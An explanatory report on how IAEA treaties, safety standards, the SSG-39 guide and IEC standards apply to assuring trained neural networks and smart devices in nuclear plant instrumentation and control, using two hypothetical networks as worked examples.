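# International frameworks for assuring AI in nuclear safety

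## Nuclear safety standards and learned components

The sensors, computers, displays and actuators that monitor, control and shut down a nuclear power plant are called its instrumentation and control. Some of this equipment performs safety functions, which are tasks that must succeed to prevent or limit an accident, such as stopping the chain reaction or cooling the fuel. Computers have helped perform these functions for decades, and regulators check their software against a specification that engineers wrote beforehand. Plants have now begun to use software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from such a specification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the safety standards that regulators around the world consult. Regulators and plant operators need to know whether those standards, or anything else the IAEA's member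 states have agreed on, give them a common framework for assuring software trained on data.

### The IAEA's legal powers

The IAEA works under its Statute, a treaty that opened for signature in October 1956. Article III allows the Agency to establish or adopt safety standards and to encourage states to share scientific and technical knowledge about civil nuclear energy. The Agency applies the standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information it has supplied. It may apply them to a state's other atomic energy activities only if that state asks. Article III also requires the Agency to respect the sovereign rights of states.

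The Statute has no article on review missions, in which foreign experts compare a plant or a regulator with the standards. These missions fit under the request clause. The IAEA guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-39, 2016) describes the standards in its front matter as the basis for the Agency's review services. A mission ends in recommendations, and the host state decides what to do with them.

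The Agency has stronger powers over projects that it assists. It may examine a reactor's design for compliance with health and safety standards, prescribe safety measures and send inspectors. If the state still fails to comply, the Agency may suspend its help and take back what it supplied. Most power reactors run without such assistance, so these powers do not normally apply when the owner of a commercial plant installs a trained neural network in it.

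### Three tiers of standards

The safety standards have three tiers. Safety Fundamentals set out the objective and principles of protection. Safety Requirements state what must be achieved, using "shall". Safety Guides, the lowest tier, recommend ways to meet the requirements, using "should".

In an IAEA Safety Guide, a "should" statement expresses an international consensus that the measure, or an equivalent alternative, is necessary. The allowance for alternatives matters for software that learns, because a developer who cannot have its behaviour checked line by line may still argue that other evidence serves the same purpose. This applies to all the detailed software recommendations in SSG-39, which is a Safety Guide.

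The IAEA also publishes many documents outside the tiers, including technical reports, which share knowledge and expert opinion. One of them, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, came out in September 2025. The IAEA issued it under its power to exchange information, not its power to set standards. Member states could comment on the draft, but the IAEA warns that the guidance is "not made on the basis of a consensus of all Member States". So if a technical report recommends a way to test a trained network, the recommendation does not commit any regulator to accepting the result.

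### What binds whom

States regulate their own nuclear plants. The IAEA safety standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations the IAEA assists. Otherwise, states may use the standards as a reference for their regulations, and many have adopted them. National law then determines whether the standards are binding, so the same "shall" statement can be a legal requirement in one country and only a recommendation in another.

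The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty that states negotiated after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. Each party must maintain a system of national safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement, and must make sure that prime responsibility for safety rests with the licence holder. In the preamble, the parties commit to fundamental safety principles rather than detailed safety standards, so a plant that departs from a Safety Guide does not, for that reason alone, put its government in breach.

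Article 18 bears directly on learned software. Parties must take steps to ensure that the technologies in a plant's design are "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis". Qualification is the formal demonstration that equipment or a method is fit for its nuclear use. The article does not bar trained networks or specify how much testing is enough.

The Convention imposes legal duties but relies on peer review to get parties to perform them. Each party writes a national report on how it has met its obligations, and the others read it and send questions. Under the timetable in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the report is due seven and a half months before the review meeting, questions at least four months before it and answers at least one month before. Delegates then discuss each report in a confidential session.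 IAEA lecture slides describe the Convention as an incentive instrument that does not work through control and sanction. The British government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) calls it the key legally binding instrument for nuclear safety.

That pressure is uneven. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of the 98 parties attended the April 2026 review meeting, 13 had submitted no national report, and 33 had submitted no written questions or comments. Participating parties sent 5,481 questions. They also named artificial intelligence (AI) as one of five major common issues, citing transparency, verification and validation, data quality, and the interaction of people with machines. They agreed that regulatory approaches "are still evolving in many Contracting Parties". The meeting's president recommended that parties describe their national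 situation on these issues before the next meeting, in April 2029. That could give regulators a broad set of national accounts to compare, but probably not before the second half of 2028, when the reports are due.

### Written software and learned components

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a designer.

A reactor might be designed to shut down by dropping its control rods if at least two of four sensors show a pressure above the limit. An engineer writes this rule as a requirement, a programmer turns it into code, and a reviewer traces each line of code back to the requirement. A tester then tries pressures on either side of the limit.

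Now take the task of recognising a failing pump from its vibration. An experienced mechanic may hear the fault without being able to write down a complete rule for it, and the IAEA's technical report gives this as a common reason for using machine learning: people cannot explain the task in the detail that ordinary programming needs. The developer instead collects N recordings, x₁ to x_N, each with a label y that marks the pump as healthy or failing. The developer also chooses a function f(x, θ), where θ stands for a set of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm searches for the θ that makes the average error small:

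(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here L is the penalty for a wrong answer on one recording. The finished component is the function with the numbers the search found. There may be only two numbers, as in a straight line that predicts a plant's heat losses from its cooling water temperature, or billions, as in a large language model.

The formula contains the examples but not the plant's actual requirement, "detect failing bearings". Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and here the nearest thing to a detailed specification is a data set. Validation means checking that the specification meets the real need, so it depends partly on whether the recordings include the failures that matter. The IAEA's experts expect performance to deteriorate as inputs move away from the training data. They add that the internal logic of deep networks, which pass data through many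 layers of calculation, is hard to follow. Developers must then validate the network by measuring its performance and by other indirect means, which may keep it out of uses that require formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

A learned component need not be erratic. A developer can fix the parameters θ before installation, so that the component stops learning and ordinarily gives the same output for the same input. The surrounding code is ordinary software and can be checked in the usual ways. However, changes in the plant or its data over time, called drift, can make the component less accurate even if nobody changes the software. A new pump or a recalibrated sensor can cause drift.

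### One worn pump and the basic safety concepts

Defence in depth means arranging several successive layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident. For example, a bearing may begin to wear in a pump that feeds water to a steam generator. Maintenance staff may notice the vibration and replace the bearing. If they don't, and the pump stops, the control system can start a spare or reduce power. If the water level keeps falling, the protection system shuts the reactor down, and emergency pumps carry away the heat that the fuel still gives off. If the fuel is still damaged, the containment building holds back the radioactive material.

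Safety classification ranks equipment by its importance to safety. The protection system and the emergency pumps rank near the top, while a vibration monitor on an ordinary pump may have no safety class. The graded approach then requires more evidence and oversight for equipment whose failure would have worse consequences. A plant might accept a learned vibration monitor after testing it against the plant's own maintenance records, but using the same network in the protection system would require much stronger evidence.

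Common cause failure occurs when one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. As an illustration, if each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both pumps, such as a batch of the wrong grease, they fail together roughly once in 1,000 demands. This is why engineers worry more about what the second pump shares with the first than about its own reliability.

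Identical copies of a program share every fault in it. Learned components can also share gaps in their training data, so two networks from different suppliers can miss the same event if neither supplier had a recording of it. A monitor in a low safety class can also matter more than its class suggests. If a plant relies on one learned monitor to decide when to service both its ordinary and emergency pumps, wear that the monitor fails to detect can build up in both sets, weakening two layers of defence at once. Regulators, plant operators and technologists who worked through a trial case with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed maintaining defence in depth among the matters to address, as the American Nuclear Society (ANS) reported in *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

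### Uses in 2026, from the library to the shutdown system

Document search is the AI use furthest from any safety function, and in the United States it is well past the pilot stage. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant to US commercial plants after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One part answers questions from regulatory and industry documents, and another finds relevant incidents from past operation. A third part, for troubleshooting, had not yet entered its pilot. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI tools and most have accepted. The operator Southern Nuclear has had its own assistant for operating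 experience since June 2025, as ANS's *AI at work* describes. A wrong answer from such a tool can still mislead an engineer who is preparing a job, but the work passes through several people and procedures before it can affect the reactor.

Some AI applications for equipment monitoring are already in use. The IAEA's 2025 report describes several plants that use algorithms to sort reports of equipment problems by severity, and some utilities that now service equipment based on its condition instead of a fixed schedule. It also describes a model in use that predicts how much moisture the steam from a boiling water reactor will carry, which helps in planning fuel reloads. But it places most proposed applications of AI in the pilot phase.

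In 2025, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) representative Saah Nazer mentioned predictive maintenance and reload planning as existing uses of AI in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. He said that the agency had received no request to use AI in the activities it regulates. Most likely, operators had used these tools only for work that needed no prior approval. Monitoring that a safety argument would rely on was still a research subject. The programme of the September 2025 meeting in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a safety analysis of learned condition monitoring as a tabletop exercise.

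Inspection brings learned components closer to the barriers that contain radioactive material. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of the US Electric Power Research Institute, describes how analysts search large volumes of ultrasonic data for cracks around the openings where long tubes pass through a reactor vessel's lid. A learned component can mark suspicious regions for an analyst to judge, or it can do the whole analysis. An analyst who looks only at the marked regions will not find a crack that the software missed. Some such tools had reached field trials by the time of the IAEA's report.

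AI for advising operators has reached the simulator stage. The IAEA's experts describe a fault-diagnosis tool that control room crews tried on a full-scope simulator, with positive results. In October 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions were building AI into training simulators. An older article, Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, likened the industry's AI to a car's collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes.

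The use of learned components to control reactors remains experimental. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Automatic control does not require a learned component, so the test is better evidence about automation than about trained networks. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes work at US national laboratories that aims to automate reactor control with AI.

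None of the applications listed in the IAEA's report uses a learned component to shut down a reactor. The older Reuters Events article ruled out using learned components for any safety-related function, and the 2026 deployments provide no evidence to the contrary. These accounts are mostly American, so they are a weaker guide to practice in China, France or Russia.

### Three meanings of "common framework"

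Regulators who call for a common framework may mean quite different things. The most modest is a shared vocabulary and shared principles, so that two regulators ask about the same matters in the same terms. The NRC's work with Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which it presents as support for the "harmonization of regulatory thinking", belongs in this category. Even the vocabulary is unsettled. On a web page it last reviewed in November 2026, the NRC almost always writes "super intelligence" where the IAEA writes "artificial intelligence", and it applies the term to tools that classify event reports.

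Shared acceptance criteria would go further, because regulators would agree on what evidence is enough. For the pump monitor, they might set the largest acceptable share of missed failures, require the developer to measure that share on pumps not used in training, and set the amount of drift at which the plant must stop relying on the monitor. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With shared criteria, a developer could submit much the same safety case in several countries, though each regulator would still make its own decision.

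Under mutual recognition, one regulator's approval would count in another state. The Statute gives the IAEA no power to license a component on behalf of its members, and the parties to the Convention reaffirmed that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. States would therefore have to agree on recognition among themselves. They would also have to agree on what they were recognising, since two regulators could apply identical criteria to the same monitor and properly reach opposite decisions. This could happen if mechanics checked the pump every week at one plant but no longer did so at the other.

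## The IAEA guide on instrumentation and control, applied to a trained network

Requirement 63 of the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1, Rev. 1, 2016) sets design requirements for any system important to safety that depends on computer-based equipment. Developers must follow "appropriate standards and practices" for the system's hardware and software throughout its service life, and must carry out the whole development under a quality management system. The requirement does not mention specifications, source code or training data, so it does not rule out a trained network. The difficulties begin with the IAEA's lower-tier guide, SSG-39, which recommends particular practices.

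*The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide* (Johnson and Duchac, 2017) explains why SSG-39 doesn't cover software in more detail. In 2009 the IAEA set out to update two older guides, one on software and one on instrumentation and control, and ended up merging them. Standards bodies were publishing on new digital topics faster than the IAEA could have revised a detailed software guide, so the drafters kept the software part elementary and "basically static". About 15 experts wrote the draft, and reviewers submitted more than 1,100 comments. A trained network running on a plant computer is software, so the guide applies to it, although its recommendations assume that a person wrote the program.

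The detail comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards for electrical and electronic equipment. IEC 61513, *Nuclear power plants* (2011), sets general requirements for instrumentation and control systems, whether hard-wired, computer-based or mixed. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, the ones most critical to safety. IEC 62138 deals with the less critical categories, and IEC 60987 covers hardware (IEC, 2007). *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) reports that most national safety authorities require the IEC standards, and that both 61513 and 60880 are under revision. A supplier is therefore likely to encounter the IAEA's recommendations as IEC clauses.

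The emphasis on process in all these documents has a technical reason. Older analogue equipment obeys physical laws, so engineers could test it at some points and rely on physics for the values in between. Software follows logic that somebody chose, and the IAEA notes in paragraph 2.12 that minor errors can make it behave unexpectedly. Tests of software therefore prove less about the values nobody tried. Under paragraph 2.13, confidence has to come largely from a disciplined development process, whose main elements are these:

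| Demand | Paragraphs of SSG-39 | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements | 2.96, 9.11 | State how outputs depend on inputs in each plant state; make software requirements complete, unambiguous and verifiable |
| Traceability | 2.68, 9.14, 9.93 | Link each requirement to the design, the code and the tests |
| Simplicity | 6.2–6.5, 9.21 | Avoid unnecessary complexity, including features that resist analysis |
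| Determinism | 7.74–7.75 | Ensure that the same inputs give the same outputs within guaranteed time limits |
| Independent verification | 2.70–2.72, 9.81 | Have people other than the designers check the work |
| Tool qualification | 7.158–7.164 | Verify software tools according to the faults they could introduce or miss; record their settings |
| Change control | 2.157–2.167, 9.49 | Analyse the impact of each change and verify the result again |
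| Diversity | 4.37–4.39, 6.57 | Consider different equipment as a backup where reliability cannot be shown |

The recommendations on simplicity and determinism apply to safety systems, such as the one that shuts down the reactor. The recommendations that software requirements be complete and traceable apply to everything important to safety.

### Two hypothetical networks

Two invented examples show how these demands work on a learned component. All their numbers are illustrative.

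Network A belongs to the protection system of a pressurised water reactor. The fuel can overheat if a layer of steam forms on its surface and insulates it from the water. A formula, g(x), gives the margin to that point from five inputs: reactor power, coolant flow, pressure, inlet temperature and a number describing how the power is spread along the fuel. Network A computes an approximation of g(x), called f(x). It has two inner layers of 32 units each and 1,281 adjustable numbers, which the developer froze after training.

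Network B helps control room staff identify faults. It takes 12,000 numbers as input, one reading per second from each of 200 sensors over one minute, and picks one of 20 fault names, such as "relief valve stuck open" or "steam generator tube leaking". Its developer trained it on 10,000 simulator runs, each with a fault that an instructor had introduced, and then froze it too.

### Writing down what the network must do

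For Network A, the developer can write the central requirement in one line. Let D be the full range of plant conditions in which the network has to work. The dangerous error is to overstate the margin, so the requirement is:

f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε for every x in D

Here ε is the largest overstatement the designers will accept. Suppose the reactor must shut down whenever the true margin g(x) falls below a limit m. The designers set the protection system to act when f(x) < m + ε. If g(x) < m, then f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε < m + ε, so the shutdown always happens. A second inequality can limit how far the network understates the margin, which prevents needless shutdowns. Ordinary code can check that each reading lies within D and take a fixed safe action if it does not. Together, these statements cover every possible input, and Network A meets paragraphs 2.96 and 9.11.

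Network B's developer has difficulty writing its requirements. The network should report a stuck relief valve when one sticks open, but its inputs are 12,000 readings, and the developer cannot say in general which combinations of them mean that a valve has stuck. In the first minute, a small leak and a faulty sensor may produce the same readings, in which case those readings have no single correct answer. Two faults may also occur together, or a fault may occur that is not among the 20.

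In paragraph 2.103, the IAEA prefers requirements that describe what a system must achieve and leave open how it does so. That helps Network B a little, since "identify the fault" is a good goal. But as a requirement, it is neither complete nor verifiable in the sense of paragraph 9.11, because the 10,000 simulator runs specify the right answer only for those 10,000 inputs.

Part of Network B's behaviour can still be specified. Paragraph 9.11(j) recommends that developers define anything the software must particularly not do. A developer could require that the display never shows "no fault" while the reactor's pressure is below a set value, and enforce this with a few lines of conventional code after the network. Such rules block some absurd answers but do not ensure that the remaining answers are right.

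### Traceability when every requirement leads to the same numbers

A reviewer can trace a line of conventional code back to its requirement, but cannot do the same for individual parameters in either network, because no one can say what each one is for.

This matters less for Network A because the whole network serves one requirement, so the developer can treat it as a single module. Under paragraph 9.28, a module's description should completely define its function, and the inequality does that. The traceability matrix then has very few rows, but each row links a requirement to a parameter file, and that file to a test that can fail.

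Network B's developer could also fill in a matrix, with one row for each of the 20 faults, but it would not serve the purpose for which the IAEA recommends it, because all 20 rows would lead to the same file. If the tests for fault 7 went badly, the developer could trace the problem only to the entire network, and a correction for fault 7 might spoil the diagnosis of fault 12.

Test coverage has a similar problem. Paragraph 9.67 recommends targets for how thoroughly the tests exercise the software's structure. One common measure in conventional programming is the share of code lines that the tests have run, because an untested line may contain an untested decision. A simple network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run every line. Both networks would score 100 per cent after one example, so the score would provide no useful evidence about either.

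### Deterministic and still unspecified

A frozen neural network is very predictable in the sense used in nuclear standards, although people often object that neural networks are unpredictable. The IAEA recommends in paragraph 7.74 that a safety system always give the same outputs for the same inputs, with a guaranteed minimum and maximum response time. Network A performs 1,216 multiplications in every cycle, whatever the state of the plant. It needs no waiting, loops of unknown length, recursion (a routine calling itself) or memory requested while the program runs. According to Berard and Kreckel, IEC 60880 keeps the last two out of the most critical functions. The network's timing could even be easier to guarantee than that of a conventional program that had to solve the formula by repeated approximation.

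A trained network can give different outputs for the same input. Graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result, and many language models select words partly at random. A developer can prevent this variation by fixing the order of the calculation and removing the random selection.

Network B can pass the same test. If it is given a combination of faults that was absent from its training, it might wrongly report a leaking tube every time, always within four milliseconds. Its behaviour would still be deterministic, and no document would define the correct diagnosis. A change in the last digit of one reading could also change the diagnosis without breaching paragraph 7.74.

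In Annex III, the IAEA describes states that judge software reliability qualitatively. They impose strict requirements on deterministic behaviour "to allow full verification and validation", and draw high confidence from the combination. Deterministic behaviour helps make full verification and validation possible for a written program with a complete specification. Network B is deterministic but cannot be fully verified and validated, so a regulator would be wrong to treat its repeatable behaviour as a sign of reliability.

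### Short programs that nobody can read

Both networks are simple by the usual measures of program complexity, since their code is short and has almost no branches. But paragraph 6.5 of the IAEA guide includes design features "not amenable to sufficient analysis or verification" among the kinds of complexity to avoid. Under paragraph 9.44, the implementation should also be readily understandable. A list of 1,281 numbers is not readily understandable, and Network B may have millions of them.

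Because a Safety Guide allows equivalent alternatives, Network A's developer can argue that a proof of the inequality is equivalent to a reader's understanding. A sceptical reviewer would probably ask why the plant needs the network at all. If the protection computer can evaluate the formula fast enough, the network adds complexity without benefit, and paragraph 6.2 is a reason to refuse it. The case for Network A is better if g(x) is a detailed simulation that takes minutes to run. Every input still has a correct output, but each one takes minutes to compute, so the evidence is also slow to produce. A plant often has the least reason to install the networks that are easiest to assure.

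Network B, by contrast, offers something new, because no one can write a formula for what it does. It also sits outside the protection system, and paragraph 9.22 accepts more complexity in systems of a lower safety class. Under paragraph 4.3, a good architecture confines features that are difficult to analyse, so that they do not undermine the safety argument for the whole plant. The designers could feed Network B through a link that physically carries data in one direction only, as paragraph 6.53 describes. A fault in the network could then never reach the protection system as data. It could still affect the plant if an operator believed a wrong diagnosis, which no electronic barrier can prevent.

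### Independent checkers, training tools and retraining

Under paragraph 2.71, the people who verify a system should be competent, set their own scope and be free from pressure by the developers. An independent team can check Network A by writing its own program for the formula and comparing the results, and Network B by commissioning new simulator runs. But if the team uses the same simulator as the developers, a leak that the simulator models badly will mislead both groups, even if the team has the organisational independence that the IAEA recommends.

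The rules on software tools are also hard to apply to training. IEC 60880 devotes its chapter 14 to errors that might come from translation tools such as compilers, which turn human-readable programs into processor instructions. Berard and Kreckel describe a broad consensus that a qualified tool must preserve the meaning of its input, and that someone must check its output comprehensively by different techniques. Training software turns examples into parameters, but it has no meaning to preserve. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will usually produce different networks from the same examples. Both runs may have worked as intended, even if the networks give different outputs for a plant state that was not in the examples.

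Paragraph 7.159 of the IAEA guide exempts a tool from verification if someone systematically and independently verifies its output. The program that trained Network A can qualify, provided that a separate check confirms the inequality for the finished network. It then does not matter how the program found the 1,281 numbers or whether it had bugs. The exemption is not available for Network B, because there is nothing to check the finished network against.

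Change control rules out the popular idea of a network that keeps learning in the plant. Under paragraph 2.131, the validated software should be identical to the software in operation, and such a network would differ from the validated version after its first adjustment. A frozen network is acceptable as long as the developer keeps its parameters, training data, and training software version and settings under the same control as source code. Paragraph 2.167 gives a close parallel from ordinary programming, where a compiler upgrade can invalidate earlier results.

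Before a change, developers should analyse its impact. In conventional software this means finding the modules affected, but retraining is harder to analyse because it can alter every parameter at once. Network A's developer can repeat the whole check, perhaps overnight. For Network B, paragraph 2.165 usefully suggests running a replacement beside the old system for a probationary period. Cases where the two versions disagreed would deserve an expert's attention, but agreement would not prove that either was right, and serious faults might be too rare to appear during the trial.

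### Diversity as the fallback

If designers cannot demonstrate adequate reliability, paragraph 6.57 allows them to add equipment that performs the same function by other means. This option is attractive for a learned component because it shifts the burden of proof away from that component.

A second system protects against the first one's errors only if it does not share them. Paragraph 4.39 applies this to errors of specification as well as of design. A conventional program that evaluated g(x) would protect against a badly trained Network A, but not against an error in g(x) itself. A separate shutdown signal based on low coolant flow would help with both, since it depends on neither the network nor the formula. For Network B, a second network trained on the same simulator would be weak support. Emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, would be better, since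 they do not require anyone to identify the fault first.

The protection system could still fail even if Network A were flawless. The IAEA suggests in paragraph 2.84 that a safety analysis should not normally claim a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system does not work when called on, lower than about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for a single system. This limit covers everything from the sensors to the equipment that the system operates. Some states set numerical limits for software, while others use only qualitative analysis. Some regulators also expect a digital protection system to have a hard-wired backup, while others permit a second digital system. A supplier who relied on diversity to justify Network A could therefore need different backups in different countries.

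### What a proof about a network can cover

The exemption for Network A's training program depends on a check that covers every input in D. Testing can cover only a finite number of inputs, but formal verification can use mathematical bounds to cover all of D, as a small example with one input shows.

Let x lie between 0 and 1, let the formula be g(x) = x², and suppose that training has produced this network:

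f(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5)

The range can be divided into 100 cells, each 0.01 wide. Both functions rise from left to right, so within a cell f is never higher than at the right edge and g is never lower than at the left edge. Subtracting g at the left edge from f at the right edge gives an upper limit on the overstatement anywhere in that cell. The largest of these limits is 0.0775, in the cell from 0.75 to 0.76, where f is at most 0.64 and g is at least 0.5625. So 100 calculations prove that the network never overstates the formula by more than 0.0775, for infinitely many values of x. The true maximum is 0.0625, and narrower cells would bring the proven limit closer to it.

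With five inputs and 100 cells for each, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, cells. A computer that checked a million cells per second would finish in under three hours. A real network would need more effort, because its parameters have mixed signs and simple bounds become loose as they pass through the layers. The proof would also have to allow for rounding on the plant's own processor. If g(x) is a slow simulation, the checker needs a guaranteed limit on how fast the simulation's results can change between the computed points, and such a limit may not exist. Still, for a small network and a known formula, this kind of evidence is realistic. The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI says that deep networks might be kept out of uses that require formal proof. That looks too pessimistic for something like Network A.

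The same method cannot cover the whole of Network B, because dividing each of its 12,000 inputs into just two cells would give a total number of cells with more than 3,600 digits. Developers of such networks can prove local properties instead. For example, they might prove that changing any of the readings in one recorded plant state by up to one per cent would not alter the diagnosis. This shows that sensor noise within that range would not affect the result. But if the diagnosis of the recorded state was wrong, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong diagnosis for all the neighbouring states. Faster computers would not help with that, because developers lack a statement of the right answer to prove.

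### Looking for knowledge inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. If it succeeded fully, a reviewer might be able to read Network B's reasoning roughly as reviewers now read code.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) further trained a small language model, Google's Gemma with about one billion parameters, on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. Lee kept a fifth of the 1,304 question-answer pairs for evaluation. Lee then compared the activity of units in the last processing layer before and after this training, picked the six that had changed most, and set their outputs to zero to see what the model would lose.

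The extra training had raised the model's average score from 0.027 to 0.150. With all six units silenced, the score fell to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant, so these units contributed something, but it was only about 9 per cent of the gain, so most of the new ability lies elsewhere. Silencing one of the six made no difference, and silencing another raised the score slightly, to 0.152.

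The score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Lee uses it to measure clarity and fluency, and acknowledges that it does not capture factual accuracy. Lee presents the method as a path towards nuclear-grade AI assurance, in which domain knowledge is traced to a small and verifiable set of components. The results show only that some units matter more than others, whereas a traceability matrix has to account for all of a component's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody was looking for.

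Interpretability could be more useful for finding faults than for proving their absence. If an examination showed that Network B recognised leaking tubes by relying on a quirk of the simulator, the developer would have good reason to reject the network. Finding no such quirk would be weak evidence for the network while most of it remained unexplained.

### Certified compilation on the TELEPERM XS platform

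Work on conventional protection software shows how much a complete specification makes possible. TELEPERM XS is a family of digital safety equipment that the French company Framatome uses for reactor protection and control. Berard and Kreckel, both of Framatome, describe how TELEPERM XS turns an engineer's drawing into instructions for a processor.

The engineer picks blocks from a menu of more than 100 types, each already qualified, and draws lines for the signals between them. One block might add two signals, and another might compare a signal with a limit. The rest of the process is automatic, and no one may intervene. A code generator turns the drawing into a C program. A second tool, which shares no source code with the first, then checks that every block and connection in the drawing has a counterpart in the program, and vice versa. It also checks that each block that supplies a signal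 runs before the block that uses it. Several orders can be correct, so the tool checks each connection rather than requiring one fixed sequence.

The compiler CompCert then produces the processor's instructions. Its developers have proved mathematically that its transformations preserve the meaning of the program, and the proof checker Rocq confirms the proof each time someone builds the compiler from source. The proof still relies on some code that nobody has proved correct, and Framatome avoids CompCert's unproven extensions.

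In 2026 Berard and Kreckel reported an improvement to how a version of this compiler copies blocks of data. On 82 processors, the routines that bring in input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast after a further change to the code generator. The change also reduced the amount of unproven code. Framatome must still complete some practical and administrative steps before introducing the improvement into the product.

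Part of the method resembles the argument for Network A. An untrusted program searches for copying operations that could be merged, and a proven checker accepts or rejects each proposal. The search can use any technique, because safety depends on the checker. For Network A, training can serve as the search and the proof of the inequality as the checker.

An engineer could in principle send Network B through such a toolchain as well, because a simple frozen network is a diagram of multiplications and additions with no loops. The comparison tool could confirm every connection, and the compiler could translate the program faithfully. The plant would then have strong evidence that its processor ran exactly the trained network, but no new evidence that the network could recognise a leaking tube. Conventional diagrams can be wrong too, and Berard and Kreckel expect that proofs of translation will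 never replace validation of the complete system. But an expert can read a conventional diagram and see, for example, that it compares the wrong pressure with the limit.

### AI that writes conventional code

An AI system can also write or check conventional software without running in the plant itself. The finished program contains no learned component, so reviewers can read it, trace it to its requirements and test it like any other program. The IAEA guide's recommendations on software implementation apply to any mixture of generated and hand-written code (paragraph 9.60).

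The AI system then counts as a software tool. It can introduce faults, so qualifying the model itself would be very difficult. However, the exemption in paragraph 7.159 applies if someone verifies its output systematically and independently. Machine-checked proofs suit this well, because a small conventional program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

Such proofs have been rare because they take a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. An AI system that wrote most of a proof would remove much of that labour. Even a failed attempt at a proof can be useful, since the failure may point to a bug in the program.

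A proof covers only the property that somebody stated. A program proven never to crash with a memory error could still shut the reactor down at the wrong pressure. To prove that it acts at the right pressure, someone has to write the correct behaviour in a formal language. For protection functions, engineers already have the requirements they need to do this. AI could therefore make it much cheaper to give conventional nuclear software the kind of evidence that TELEPERM XS has for its compiler.

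Independence also matters here. Framatome's comparison tool shares no code with its code generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error. If a supplier had one AI model write the program, the formal specification and the proof, the same misreading of the original requirement could appear in all three, and the proof would still pass checking. Under paragraph 2.70, somebody other than the developers would have to compare the formal specification with what the plant needs.

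## Smart devices and inspection software: qualifying what cannot be fully inspected

Code review, traceability and proof all require someone outside the supplier's team to be able to examine the software, but nuclear plants already contain equipment whose software no outsider can examine. A commercial pressure transmitter, for example, may contain a microprocessor whose program the manufacturer treats as a trade secret, so regulators have had to decide what other evidence to accept. More recently, they have had to assess machine-learning software that searches ultrasonic recordings for cracks. An engineer could understand the transmitter's program if the manufacturer disclosed it, but a reviewer who has every parameter of a neural network may still not understand how it works.

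### Smart devices and the IAEA's safety report

A smart device is a sensor, relay, power supply or similar item that uses built-in software or programmable logic to perform a limited function. The buyer can adjust settings, such as the measuring range, but cannot reprogram the device. Nuclear plants buy these devices because manufacturers have stopped making many analogue versions, and the nuclear market is too small to justify products designed for it. Manufacturers typically follow general industrial standards, and some devices have safety certificates from the oil, rail or aircraft industries.

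In February 2020, 43 designers, users and regulators from 20 countries met in Vienna to compare how they show that such devices are suitable, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA addresses safety of smart devices in nuclear plants*. The IAEA noted that qualifying a device is often almost impossible without the vendor's cooperation, and that vendors tend to protect their designs. It planned to publish a safety report later that year. Its *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety* came out in January 2023 as No. 111 in the Safety Reports Series.

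The report covers qualification, common cause failure and the management of later changes. According to its foreword, there is "limited regulatory consensus" on using smart devices safely in nuclear safety systems, and its guidance is expert opinion without the standing of a Safety Guide. The IEC had published IEC 62671, a standard for the same class of device, ten years earlier. Picca, of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and co-authors describe a related IAEA project on commercial off-the-shelf devices. They wanted reasonable assurance that a device is of high quality and introduces no new, unanalysed failure modes into the plant.

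### The common position of eleven organisations

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) is a more detailed agreement, with a chapter on smart sensors and actuators. The task force's eleven members come from nine countries:

- Belgium: Bel V
- Canada: the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission
- China: the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center
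- Finland: STUK
- Germany: BASE and TÜV Rheinland
- South Korea: KAERI and KINS
- Spain: CSN
- Sweden: SSM
- United Kingdom: ONR

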